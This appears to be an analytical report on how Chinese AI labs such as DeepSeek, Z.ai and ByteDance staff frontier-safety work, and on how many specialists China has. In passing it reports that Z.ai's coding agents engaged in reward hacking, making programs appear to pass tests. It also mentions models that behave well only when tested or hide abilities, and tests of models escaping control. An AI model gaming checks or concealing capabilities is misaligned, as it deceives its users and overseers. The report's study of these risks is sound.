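Labs do find people for safety work that matters to their products. The technicians who spoke to Lingua Sinica had been working for months on restraining AI agents before the regulator issued its views on the subject. One developer's main difficulty was stopping an agent from hacking websites. That developer's team had written an internal safety framework that drew on published work by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. This suggests that engineers at a Chinese lab can learn a fair amount about frontier safety from abroad when they have a practical reason to.

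### Z.ai and the Seoul commitments

Z.ai is the most detailed case of a Chinese lab promising frontier-safety work and not visibly delivering it. It was the only Chinese company among the sixteen that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, as Carnegie Endowment notes. The companies agreed to publish protocols for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. The text, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits them to assigning "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to the work, so Z.ai promised to staff it as well as to write a document.

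The protocols were due by February 2025. An accountability tracker found that by then Z.ai had provided no evidence of implementing the commitments in any of their five main areas, according to Inferential Gap. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, published in July 2026, Z.ai confirmed that it had not yet published an official safety framework. It said it had an internal plan for keeping advanced AI under control but had not released it because the field was changing quickly and many uncertainties remained.

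The tracker covered only what companies made public, so Z.ai may have done more than it showed. The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog group that runs the tracker, found that most of the signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had also fallen short on at least part of the promise. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with published policies, including Meta and xAI but not Z.ai.

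A shortage of chips is a poor explanation for this failure, because writing a framework takes almost no compute. A small workforce doesn't explain it very well either, since METR's list includes Magic, a small American start-up that builds coding models. Being on the US Entity List might have made it harder for Z.ai to get outside help, but Z.ai was added only in 2025, and it had signed the commitments in May 2024.

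Labenz guesses that Chinese signatories never published frameworks because a lab that published its own standard might seem to be overstepping. Companies are in contact with regulators every week, if not every day, and both sides regard setting standards as the government's job. The Future of Life Institute takes a harsher view. It describes deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity" towards the risks of highly advanced AI, and recommends that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek stop doing so.

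Z.ai's other survey answers make a general staff shortage look less likely. Its safety centre has more than ten technical employees, who work on product safety, including jailbreak prevention. The company also reported having a formal emergency plan, a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and points of contact at government agencies. These answers are self-reported, and running a duty roster takes different skills from designing a biological evaluation. Still, a company that can organise all this could probably have spared a few people to write a framework.

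### The reply from the people-first side

Low priority may result partly from a lack of specialists. A lab where no one has worked on extreme risks has nobody to argue for testing when managers set the budget, or to explain why a harmless-looking result might be wrong. Chen thinks the scepticism she met was mostly instinctive and patient discussion could change some minds. A few experienced employees could have that discussion every week, which a visiting foreigner can't do.

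Managers who decide to give safety a higher priority will also need specialists quickly. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the Chinese government kept companies from launching chatbots for about six months in 2023 while officials wrote standards. If it demanded dangerous-capability evaluations tomorrow, every lab would have to look for evaluators at the same time. Managers would change their priorities within days, but training someone to build a reliable test takes much longer.

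This reply is persuasive about what would happen after demand increased, but it explains less about the present. A company that had tried and failed to build a frontier-safety team would have left some trace, such as job openings that stayed unfilled for months or managers complaining that they could not fill them. The public evidence on Z.ai's Seoul commitments contains no such trace, and low priority explains that episode better than a shortage of chips or people.

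### What each explanation predicts

One way to separate the explanations would be to give labs access to shared computing facilities reserved for safety evaluations and see how they respond. A lab held back by a shortage of chips would use the facilities heavily, a lab with other priorities would show little interest, and a lab without specialists would have few good evaluations to run.

European law may test the labs' priorities. In May 2026 Inferential Gap expected several Chinese companies to rush to meet the EU's rules for the most advanced models before enforcement began in August. If a lab quickly produces competent evaluations once a regulator demands them, its earlier inaction was probably a choice. Poor evaluations despite adequate compute and a real effort to hire would suggest a shortage of specialists.

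| What the lab gains | If chips are the limit | If low priority is the limit | If people are the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Existing staff run more and longer tests | The chips go to training and to serving customers | Testing changes little, unless the chips free engineers from adapting models to domestic hardware |
| Money | Testing grows once the lab can buy or rent more compute | Safety spending stays close to what the rules require | The lab advertises safety posts and struggles to fill them |
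| Specialists | They design good tests that wait for chip time | Managers give them product or compliance work | The lab runs better tests on the chips it already has |

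## How Chinese labs staff their safety work

Knowing a lab's total staff and how many of them work on frontier safety would help show whether it has enough people for that work. Outsiders know roughly how many people DeepSeek employs, but not how many work on safety. For most other Chinese labs, outsiders have only a promise, a job advertisement or a survey answer as evidence.

### How many people work at DeepSeek

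When R1 made DeepSeek famous in early 2025, founder Liang Wenfeng said the company had a team of just 160 people, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers* (2026). Tao (2026), in *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*, puts the core team behind R1 at about 150. Tao also cites the Chinese news site Jiemian, which reported a total of more than 300 people by the time DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026. As of September, the company had not disclosed a newer figure of its own.

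Visitors who met DeepSeek's heads of data and infrastructure also put the company's headcount at 300. In notes that circulated in June 2026, they reported that it did not want to grow much for now. But on 25 June DeepSeek announced that it aimed to at least double the size of every department. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) links the plan to the company's ambition to help develop artificial general intelligence, or AI that exceeds human abilities.

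The announcement is better evidence of DeepSeek's plans because it came from the company, while the visitors were passing on an impression from a conversation. Both accounts may have been accurate at the time. DeepSeek completed its first funding round in June, raising 50 billion yuan (about US$7.4 billion), and that much new money could have changed its hiring plans. If DeepSeek had 300 employees in the spring and meets its target, it will have at least 600.

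Academic studies give different numbers because they count authors. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) found 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five major papers. A Hoover Institution update (2026) added the V3.2 and V4 papers and found 356, despite a stricter rule for including people. In both studies, 31 people appeared on every paper.

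The 60 per cent increase in contributors, from 223 to 356, doesn't measure growth in staff. The total is cumulative, so it still includes people who worked on a paper in 2024 and then left. Some contributors may never have been employees. The R1 paper alone credits 194 people, 34 more than Liang's figure for the whole team.

Interns may explain part of that gap, because a company can leave them out of its headcount while crediting them on a paper. The technology newsletter Interconnected (2026) calls interns the "workhorses" of China's leading labs. Some of the authors' recorded affiliations are also odd. OpenAlex, the research catalogue Zegart and Johnston used for affiliations, placed 15 of 201 authors at American institutions, including a children's hospital. Some of these people may be outside collaborators, and others may share a name with a DeepSeek researcher.

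The core of 31 is more informative than the total. Anyone credited on all seven papers was also credited on the first five, so an unchanged core suggests that DeepSeek has kept its most experienced researchers. Nearly all of them worked in research and engineering. The group could have built up years of experience in safety testing if DeepSeek had assigned some of them to it, but the author lists don't show whether it did.

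Company registries, by contrast, can understate a lab's workforce. A profile by Exovera (2025) reproduces an official entry for DeepSeek that lists four employees enrolled in social security, one-fortieth of Liang's figure. The entry is not a count of DeepSeek's total workforce, because it covers only one company in Hangzhou, founded in July 2023, and DeepSeek also has a company in Beijing.

### DeepSeek's hiring in 2026

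DeepSeek's June recruitment drive covered 33 types of job in Beijing and Hangzhou. Yicai Global lists seven broad areas: full-stack development and algorithms, core AI systems, operations and maintenance, product development, model data strategy, deep learning research, and corporate functions. The company was recruiting for every department at the time, so the absence of safety from the list suggests that DeepSeek had no separate safety department. It might still have been hiring safety staff, since a red-teamer could work in deep learning research and a compliance officer in corporate functions.

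Doubling every department would also leave their relative sizes unchanged. If DeepSeek had no frontier safety staff, it would still have none after doubling, and if five of its 300 employees worked on frontier safety, it would have ten out of 600.

In September DeepSeek opened about 150 more positions, equal to half its estimated workforce in the spring. All were in engineering, and Tao reports that none was a research post. Cui Tianyi, who leads the new team that turns DeepSeek's models into agents, announced the openings on X. He mainly wanted people with two to ten years of experience to work on backend systems and on the computing infrastructure for agents. He said the company's data, training jobs and users were increasing sharply and its existing systems might not keep up.

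Some of these engineers could be useful for frontier safety. Cui lists agent environments, evaluation tasks and containers (isolated spaces for running software) among the things that were multiplying. A cyber evaluation needs much the same infrastructure, because testers have to run an agent many times in isolation. However, most evaluation at an AI company checks whether a model has improved at ordinary tasks such as coding. Neither Yicai Global nor Tao mentions any plan to have the new engineers test for dangerous abilities.

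DeepSeek probably lacked staff in many areas besides safety. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Tao that the company was strengthening its previously thin engineering, operations and customer-service capabilities. Its lack of a visible safety team is therefore less striking than it would be at a company that had already built all its other departments. Safety also has to compete with several other overdue expansions.

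Counting vacancies is a poor way to measure staffing, as the September drive shows. Its 150 positions fell into just two categories, so someone counting advertisements might have recorded two vacancies. A company can also leave an advertisement online without ever filling the post. Wu and colleagues found 47 postings at DeepSeek in June, but the number of people the company intended to hire can't be inferred from that count. Their comparison of six Chinese companies covers eight areas of work, from coding agents to wearable devices, but not safety, so it doesn't provide an estimate of how many of the 1,604 postings were for safety jobs.

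### Signs of safety work at DeepSeek

DeepSeek's early papers partly show how the company is organised. According to Zegart and Johnston, the first paper lists a compliance team of seven people, a business team of eight, a design team of two and 36 data annotators, who label examples for training. The paper on V3 lists 148 of its 197 authors under research and engineering and 17 under "Business & Compliance", but has no category for safety.

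The seven compliance staff probably dealt with regulators and legal requirements, though their tasks aren't listed. The later category is even less precise because it combines compliance staff with people in business roles. One contributor to V3 appears under both research and compliance. In a company of fewer than 200 people, someone could easily do safety work part-time without having it in their title. Some annotators may also have labelled harmful requests. The lists don't rule out safety work, but they give no sign of a dedicated frontier-safety team.

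The one report that DeepSeek tested its models for extreme risks appeared in the South China Morning Post in September 2025. Citing unnamed sources, the newspaper reported that the company had completed an internal evaluation of frontier risks and had not published the results. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, describe it as an assessment of risks to public safety and social stability. That description could cover cyberattacks, politically sensitive content or both. DeepSeek could not be reached for comment, and nobody has disclosed when the evaluation took place or what it included.

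If the report is right, DeepSeek got some kind of risk testing done while it was still a small company. That would count against the strongest version of the staff-shortage argument, that a small lab has nobody available to test at all. It wouldn't show that the tests were good, since DeepSeek could have used experienced specialists, borrowed a few engineers for two weeks or hired an outside firm.

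The secrecy may reflect incentives more than the quality of the work. Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore non-profit, points out that American companies publish risk assessments partly to help them raise money. Chang and Hsiao report that Chinese companies avoid drawing attention to risks because regulators and investors are reluctant to accept a model that seems risky. Public evidence could therefore understate how much safety work DeepSeek and similar companies do, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

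### Compliance departments

Chinese labs organise safety work in roughly three ways. They employ compliance staff to satisfy the regulator, ask the engineers who train a model to make it safer, or set up a separate team for frontier safety. A company can do all three, but separate teams are new and rare.

Companies that offer AI services to the Chinese public need compliance work because they depend on the internet regulator for permission to operate, as Lingua Sinica notes. The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) lists the system's main elements as algorithm filings, safety assessments and enforcement campaigns in its report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). Before launching a generative AI service, a provider has to complete a safety assessment and file with the regulator. It also has to put visible and hidden labels on AI-generated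 material.

Compliance creates regular work for lawyers, reviewers and test writers. Someone has to write the 2,000 questions in the national standard's test bank, judge the model's answers and update the library of 10,000 keywords every week. If a reviewer spends three minutes on each answer, one pass through all 2,000 takes 100 hours, or about two and a half working weeks. A handful of people could manage that for a single model, but a company with many products would need more. CAICT advises companies to train data annotators in safety and monitor their work. Since April 2026 companies have also had to set up ethics committees, which take up some of senior staff's time.

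A reviewer who is good at spotting answers that break content rules may still not know whether laboratory instructions would work.

CAICT reports that two large platform companies, Tencent and Alibaba, have established organisations to govern AI safety, but it doesn't give their size. Alibaba applies its risk controls throughout a product's life, covering personal information, content safety, model safety and intellectual property. "Model safety" could include frontier risks, but the other three are issues that a legal or moderation department would normally handle.

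A larger safety team doesn't necessarily have more influence. CAICT warns that small departments struggle to influence large corporate groups. In a big company, one business department usually handles AI safety, but decisions about it also involve IT, research, legal and compliance staff. A safety manager at Alibaba may therefore have more colleagues than one at DeepSeek but find it harder to delay a release. At a start-up, the person who finds a problem might work closely with the person who can fix it.

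CAICT also doubts that companies can simply extend their existing security departments to AI. Ordinary data-security rules often don't cover where training data came from or how engineers cleaned it, and developers have trouble turning broad principles into practical tests. These problems result from a lack of experience as much as a lack of staff, so hiring more people with conventional compliance backgrounds would not solve them.

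The think tank knows of more demanding tests. It recommends that professional security teams attack models as an adversary would, and it discusses ways to catch a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. One method uses what looks like a routine task to reveal abilities the model has been hiding. CAICT names Anthropic, Apollo Research and OpenAI among the organisations developing such methods. A Chinese compliance manager could learn from the report that these tests exist, but would not find a Chinese company to follow in that passage.

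### The Industry Alliance's promises

Many Chinese developers have promised to create safety teams. Seventeen companies were the first to sign the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which CAICT drafted. They agreed to appoint a leader responsible for safety and security, set up specialised teams to assess risks, and have red-teaming experts rigorously test models before each release or update.

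DeepSeek was among the 17, although an English translation renders its name as "DeepQuest". Z.ai, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, also signed. MiniMax signed under its registered name, Shanghai Xiyu. Moonshot and StepFun were not among the first signatories.

The text sets no minimum team size or budget, so a company could keep these promises with very few people. It also doesn't require a company to publish the name of its safety leader. The promised tests of large models focus on general reasoning and on performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A hospital chatbot that gives wrong doses is a serious problem, but testing for it requires different expertise from testing for biological weapons risks. The commitment on frontier research mentions uncontrollable behaviour in AI agents, alongside bias and discrimination.

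The Chinese promises closely resemble the Seoul commitments, and Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, believes the Seoul commitments directly inspired them. He also notes that the Seoul signatories agreed to define red lines that a model should not cross and to decide what they would do if it did, whereas the Chinese text puts more emphasis on data and infrastructure security.

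A company can't tell whether a model has crossed a red line on cyberattacks unless someone can measure the model's hacking ability, so a company that takes such a red line seriously needs a safety specialist. A company that makes only a general promise to manage risk can leave the work to whoever already handles compliance.

CnAISDA, a network of Chinese AI safety organisations, issued a later version of the commitments, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). It repeats the promises about teams and red-teaming experts, and adds a commitment to assess the misuse of AI in frontier fields and prevent it in high-risk situations. The framework doesn't specify those situations or the expertise a team should have.

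It is hard to tell how far companies have met their commitments. CAICT reports that 22 companies had signed the original commitments by January 2026 and that 18 disclosed their practices in July 2025. Yet Inferential Gap concluded in May 2026 that the signatories had not publicly detailed how they were meeting the commitments. The two accounts could both be true if companies described their general practices but left out the details that matter for staffing, such as who tested which model and how.

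Singer sees reason to take the commitments seriously anyway, because CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also guides the alliance. In 2019 and 2020, the alliance's working groups produced recommendations and an industry pledge that later formed the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the safety-team commitments also lead to rules, a regulator could one day ask each company to name its safety leader and provide a record of the team's tests. For now, a company can arguably keep its commitment by appointing a two-person team.

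### Safety work by the engineers who train models

A lab can also do safety work without giving anyone a safety title. For example, the developer who told Lingua Sinica's group how hard it was to stop an agent from hacking websites was also responsible for training that agent. In this arrangement, the engineers who know most about a model's behaviour also deal with its faults.

Some of these faults make the product worse, which gives engineers a commercial reason to fix them. Inferential Gap mentions that Z.ai's coding agents have engaged in reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the task properly. Customers won't pay for an agent that makes a program appear to pass its tests without fixing it. The techniques engineers use against this behaviour may also help them control more capable systems later.

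A few people can also teach a model to refuse harmful requests as part of ordinary post-training. CAICT describes how engineers can fine-tune a model on a small, carefully written set of safety questions and answers, then train it to prefer safe replies to unsafe ones. A count of safety employees will not include this work. If ten engineers each spend a third of their time on safety, the lab has the equivalent of more than three full-time safety staff.

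This arrangement has a serious weakness for frontier safety. Post-training engineers usually check whether a model refuses dangerous requests, while dangerous-capability evaluations measure what it could do if it didn't refuse. An engineer can therefore keep improving a model's refusal rate without learning how dangerous the model is. This matters for open-weight models because someone who removes the refusals can use the underlying capabilities.

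A team that trains both a model's capabilities and its safeguards can also have a conflict of interest, because it has to judge whether its own safety training is good enough to release the model. A separate tester would have less to lose by recommending a delay. During post-training, Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 data and practice environments for finding software vulnerabilities, and it also relied on post-training to limit misuse of that skill, though different people may have done the two jobs.

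### ByteDance's separate safety team

The clearest example of a dedicated frontier-safety team at a Chinese company is the Alignment & Preparedness team that ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, created in October 2026. Seed began recruiting ten researchers that month in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human goals, and preparedness here means planning for emerging risks.

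AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) describes the announcement as a rare disclosure by a major Chinese developer. It cites a report in The Paper, a state-backed newspaper, that ByteDance's Seed was the first leading Chinese lab to set up a separate department for safety and alignment. Z.ai already had a safety centre, but its staff worked on product safety.

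The new team plans to work on safety training at several stages of a model's development, automated tests for vulnerabilities, test environments for agents, and tools to monitor and explain a model's behaviour. Seed also wants independent testing and plans to work with universities and research institutions. The planned work is much closer to frontier safety than anything in the national content standard.

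Ten researchers could do a useful amount of testing, and ByteDance could easily afford their salaries. In the illustrative budget used earlier, one release needed 144 person-weeks of evaluation. Ten people who each work 46 weeks a year provide 460 person-weeks, enough for three releases. Evaluating three would leave almost no time for the rest of the team's agenda, so the team would probably evaluate fewer models or need help from other departments.

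Seed also promised the team computing capacity comparable to that of the teams building its most advanced models. It didn't specify whether it meant chips per researcher or total chips. Either would be generous for an industry that complains of having too few chips for safety work. The promise suggests that managers at a large company can move chips to safety work once they decide it matters. Seed's reasons were partly commercial, since it expects safety to determine whether companies can deploy models on a large scale.

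The recruitment drive is also some evidence that experienced people are scarce, since ByteDance chose to search in two countries when it could have moved ten of its own engineers into the team. This isn't decisive, because companies advertise for many reasons, including publicity. How long the posts take to fill, and whether the people hired have run frontier evaluations before, would be more informative. The ten posts don't count as staff until they are filled.

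### Z.ai's interpretability money

Z.ai has made a much larger promise without specifying a number of jobs. Tang Jie's plan to commit about 10 billion yuan to interpretability comes from a letter he sent employees on 11 July 2026, which set out the company's long-term strategy and ended with a section on safety. The letter gave no currency, and Inferential Gap presumes that Tang meant yuan.

That would be more than a third of what the company raised in its recent share sale, and even a small part of it would pay for a large team. If a researcher costs one million yuan a year and Z.ai spends a tenth of the total on people, it could employ 200 researchers for five years. The salary is an assumption and the tenth is arbitrary, but a much smaller fraction would still pay for more interpretability researchers than the ten people ByteDance wants for its entire safety team.

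The letter followed a volatile week for Z.ai's share price, and Inferential Gap reads it partly as a justification to staff and investors for spending heavily on fundamental research instead of pursuing quick revenue. The very large round number may therefore be more of an ambition than a budget. Tang apparently set no timetable and didn't say how the money would be split between chips and salaries.

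Tang's interest in safety seems genuine. In 2024 he attended the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, and signed a statement calling AI safety a global public good. In 2025 he co-authored a paper on how to keep systems far more intelligent than humans in line with human intentions. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a separate statement on red lines for AI. Z.ai therefore has at least one senior person who can argue for safety when managers divide up the budget.

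Inferential Gap had proposed a large recruitment drive for interpretability as an early test of the promise, but no such drive is publicly known. That doesn't prove that nothing has happened, since Z.ai could be hiring quietly, moving its own researchers into the field or funding university groups. Even if the company hired 200 interpretability researchers, it might still lack people to design a biological or cyber evaluation, because finding out how a model produces an answer is a different job from finding out whether the answer would help an attacker.

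### Comparisons between labs

The available figures count very different things. Only the rows for ByteDance and Z.ai refer specifically to safety posts or safety staff.

| Company | Figure | Date | What it measures |
|---|---:|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 160 | Early 2025 | Team size given by the founder, reported by Yicai Global |
| DeepSeek | 194 | January 2025 | Contributors to the R1 paper, counted by Zegart and Johnston |
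| DeepSeek | More than 300 | April 2026 | Total staff according to Jiemian, cited by Tao |
| DeepSeek | 356 | June 2026 | Authors across seven papers, counted by the Hoover Institution |
| DeepSeek | About 150 | September 2026 | Engineering vacancies |
| Z.ai | More than 10 | July 2026 | Technical staff in its safety centre, as reported by the company |
| ByteDance Seed | 10 | October 2026 | Vacancies on its new safety team, reported by AsiaOne |
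| OpenAI | 265 | December 2024 | Authors of the system card for its o1 model, counted by Zegart and Johnston |

OpenAI's o1 system card reports on testing, but its 265 authors may include people who trained the model or ran its servers and never designed a safety test. Zegart and Johnston use the list as a peer group for all of DeepSeek's researchers, including those who built its models. Treating the list as a count of safety specialists could misleadingly suggest that OpenAI had more of them than DeepSeek had employees at the time.

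A fair comparison of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with the Chinese labs would count the people who spend most of their time on frontier safety, which author lists don't show. It would also include the part-time safety work of model engineers on both sides and exclude people who mainly moderate content. Without such a count, the evidence supports the narrower conclusion that ByteDance has only recently begun to recruit a visible frontier-safety team, while DeepSeek has announced a large expansion without identifying any safety posts.

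## How many frontier-safety specialists China has

ByteDance's search for ten safety researchers would be hard if China had 50 suitable people and fairly easy if it had 500. Nobody has published a headcount, and any estimate depends on who counts as a specialist. Thousands of people in China have probably co-written a paper on AI safety. A few hundred may work mainly on frontier safety, and perhaps a few dozen have run a dangerous-capability evaluation on a leading model.

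### Authors of safety papers

Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, advises companies and government bodies on AI safety and surveys Chinese research in the field. Its spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, found nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier safety over the previous six months. Topics included unlearning (making a trained model forget hazardous material), the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and tests for power-seeking behaviour. The 2026 edition came out in July, according to Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that this time Concordia counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025.

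Output has therefore almost quadrupled in two years, though the comparison is rough. The 2024 figure is a six-month average, while the later figures are for single months, when output can jump because of a conference deadline.

The published figures are for papers, but they allow a rough estimate of the number of authors. NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, accepted 5,823 papers with 25,677 authors in 2025, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*. That is about 4.4 authors per paper. At the same ratio, 36 papers a month would involve about 1,900 authors a year, and 57 a month about 3,000. Some of those people work outside China, but Concordia counts only frontier-safety papers, and a count that included research on bias or privacy would be much higher.

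Most of these authors probably couldn't run a safety programme. A paper's author list can include a student who ran one experiment and a professor who supervised from a distance. Counting one lead author per paper gives between 430 and 680 people a year, or fewer if some people led more than one. Anyone who has led a frontier-safety study is a safety specialist in the broad sense, but leading a study on unlearning, for example, is little preparation for testing whether a model can break into a network.

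### The research groups

Concordia's 2026 report identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes. Its 2024 report identified 11. Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, said in an autumn 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, that around 31 groups had each published a few safety papers. The apparent fall from 31 to 28 may only reflect a stricter threshold, since the number of papers rose over the same period.

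80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance*, a career guide, names several of the main groups. Peking University's Alignment and Interaction Research Lab studies the safety of frontier systems and the risks of artificial general intelligence. Quanshi Zhang's lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University concentrates on interpretability. Fu Jie's project at Shanghai AI Lab works on formally verifiable AI, meaning systems that can be mathematically proven to have certain properties. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence does technical work on AI risks and uses its conferences to promote international coordination. The guide also recommends Tsinghua University's Foundations of Machine Learning Lab and Xudong Pan's safety research at Fudan University, but doesn't describe their topics.

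Shanghai AI Lab is the most prolific of these institutions and co-authored roughly one in ten of the papers Concordia counted. Tse listed Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong as the top five cities for safety research. The start-ups with the strongest models are in the first three, so they have safety researchers nearby.

Alignment, interpretability and formal verification are useful to a lab, but they are mostly about understanding or improving a model, and a researcher can specialize in them without ever writing a biological threat scenario. China also has a sizeable group of governance researchers, at places such as the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. They mostly study policy, so they don't add much to the supply of testers. According to the Carnegie Endowment, CnAISDA describes itself as China's counterpart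 to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and other countries. But it is a network of existing institutions, so adding its members to the total would count the same people twice.

The number of people in the 28 groups is unknown. Academic safety groups in other countries often have between five and 15 members, including doctoral students. If the Chinese groups are similar, they have between 140 and 420 people in total, with a midpoint of 280. Some of those people work on safety only part-time, and the estimate excludes people who work on it full-time at companies or in smaller groups that Concordia left out.

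Global counts of the field are a poor check on this estimate. A rough count in September 2025 found about 620 full-time technical safety staff worldwide, but it included only one Chinese technical group, ten people at Peking University, and left out Shanghai AI Lab. 80,000 Hours also thinks there are probably only a few hundred full-time technical safety researchers worldwide, based on organisations it had identified. Adding 280 people in China to the 610 counted elsewhere would make the Chinese share nearly a third. That share would be too high if many of the 280 are students with other work, but China's near-absence from the global count is clearly due more to who did the counting than to a lack of specialists in China.

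### People who have tested a leading model

No estimate exists of how many people in China have run dangerous-capability evaluations on a leading model. Few organisations are known to have done such work. In 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia published the results of frontier-risk evaluations covering more than 20 models and seven areas of risk, AI Frontiers reports. Concordia also runs a platform that monitors the risks of new models, and released the platform's second version in July 2026.

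A few more examples appeared in the autumn of 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a Shanghai safety lab with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models for signs that they could escape human control. Tencent published outside evaluations of its Hy4 model's frontier risks, and DeepSeek commissioned a third party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape control. If outsiders designed and ran those tests, they also gained most of the experience. Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and someone had to measure those abilities to know whether the change had worked.

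If six to ten organisations have done this kind of testing, with five to ten people closely involved at each, China has between 30 and 100 people with the experience. The number of organisations and the number of people at each are both guesses. Companies may also have tested models without saying so, as DeepSeek reportedly did in 2025. For comparison, the same global count includes about 100 technical staff at three specialist evaluators: Britain's AISI, METR and Apollo Research. It doesn't list evaluators inside American labs separately.

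Organisations that have tested models for years may still lack this experience. CAICT, the state-backed think tank, has an evaluation platform called Fangsheng. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the British and American safety institutes, says Fangsheng checked models' output for problems such as gender bias, violent content and violations of "public order and morality". CAICT later evaluated coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China. This later evaluation is much closer to frontier safety, but it measured the models' safeguards, not their hacking ability.

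Few model releases have given people at the labs a chance to learn frontier-safety work. Thorbecke, writing about Chinese companies, cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026. Only 3.6 per cent, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer, and not all of those reports would have included dangerous-capability evaluations.

| Who counts as a specialist | Rough number in China | Basis |
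|---|---:|---|
| Authors of frontier-safety papers in one year | 1,900–3,000 | Concordia's monthly paper counts and the NeurIPS ratio of authors to papers |
| Researchers who work mainly on frontier safety | 140–420 | 28 key groups with an assumed five to 15 members each |
| People who have run dangerous-capability evaluations on a leading model | No published estimate; perhaps 30–100 | Six to ten organisations with an assumed five to ten people each |

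### The wider supply of AI researchers

China has no general shortage of AI researchers. In the Carnegie Endowment's sample of authors at NeurIPS 2025, 41 per cent worked in China, up from 27 per cent three years earlier, while the US share fell from 46 per cent to 34 per cent. If the sample is representative, about 10,500 of the conference's authors worked in China, nearly 40 times the middle estimate of 280 people working mainly on frontier safety. The conference covers many kinds of AI research, but labs might train some of these authors as safety specialists.

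In December 2025, the recruitment platform Maimai reported that applicants for AI jobs in China outnumbered openings for the first time, according to Caixin Global's *China's AI Talent Supply Outpaces Demand, Survey Shows* (2025). AI job postings rose by nearly 544 per cent in the first ten months of that year, but applications rose by nearly 672 per cent, so applications per posting rose by about a fifth. Many applicants may have had little relevant experience, and about 17 per cent of the postings were for non-technical jobs such as law, finance and marketing. China could therefore still be short of people who can test a model for biological risks.

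A study of job postings by Wu and colleagues, for the research group Epoch AI, suggests that Chinese developers are used to hiring people and training them on the job. Chinese companies required an average of 1.6 years' experience and American labs 5.5 years, based on 1,258 technical postings at ten firms on 23 June 2026. Where a posting gave a range, the researchers used the lower figure. Nearly a fifth of the open engineering roles at the Chinese companies were for campus recruits, and ByteDance has a programme, Top Seed, for current students and recent graduates.

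Chinese postings that stated an experience requirement asked for an average of 3.4 years, so about half of the postings behind the 1.6-year average must have counted as zero. The study's notes conflict on which ones. According to one note, the researchers counted every posting without a stated requirement as zero, but according to another, they counted only campus postings as zero and excluded other postings without a stated requirement. The 3.4-year figure avoids this problem and is a better guide to what the companies want from experienced recruits.

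The published study doesn't count safety roles, and a low count would be weak evidence that a lab has few specialists. Denain and Hutcheson found in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026) that research of all kinds made up only 12 per cent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI in March 2026. Safety research is only part of that, so a lab might have few safety vacancies even if it already employed many specialists.

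### How long retraining takes

No published study seems to have measured how long a capable machine-learning researcher needs to become useful in frontier safety. The time must depend on the task. An engineer who already does post-training can start teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests almost immediately, because the methods are the same. Learning to run an existing test with ready-made software such as Inspect might take a few weeks.

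Learning to design a test takes longer. AISI and SpecterOps spent five months on the Zero Energy cyber range, so a newcomer would need about half a year to follow one such project from design to results. The EU's Code of Practice suggests three years of relevant work as one possible qualification for an evaluator. Six months to three years therefore seems a reasonable estimate for a strong researcher. The shorter time is more likely for someone who works beside an experienced evaluator, but a Chinese start-up may not have one.

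A Chinese lab or institute with enough money could presumably build a team of safety specialists by recruiting from other fields. AISI, METR and Apollo Research all date from 2023 and had about 100 technical staff between them two years later. Few people had tested models for dangerous abilities before 2023, so many of those staff must have come from other fields and learned on the job.

Some of the necessary knowledge comes from outside machine learning. A machine-learning researcher can't learn in six months what a virologist knows about why an experiment fails, and has to work with someone who already knows it. China has people who work on both AI and biology, and *AI Safety in China #23* mentions Chinese papers on safer protein models. But knowing how to make a protein model safer is different from knowing which step of making a weapon would stop a novice who had no help from a model.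 According to The Cognitive Revolution, the biological tests of DeepSeek's models on Concordia's monitoring platform measured refusals. Writing those tests takes less biological expertise than measuring how much a model could actually help.

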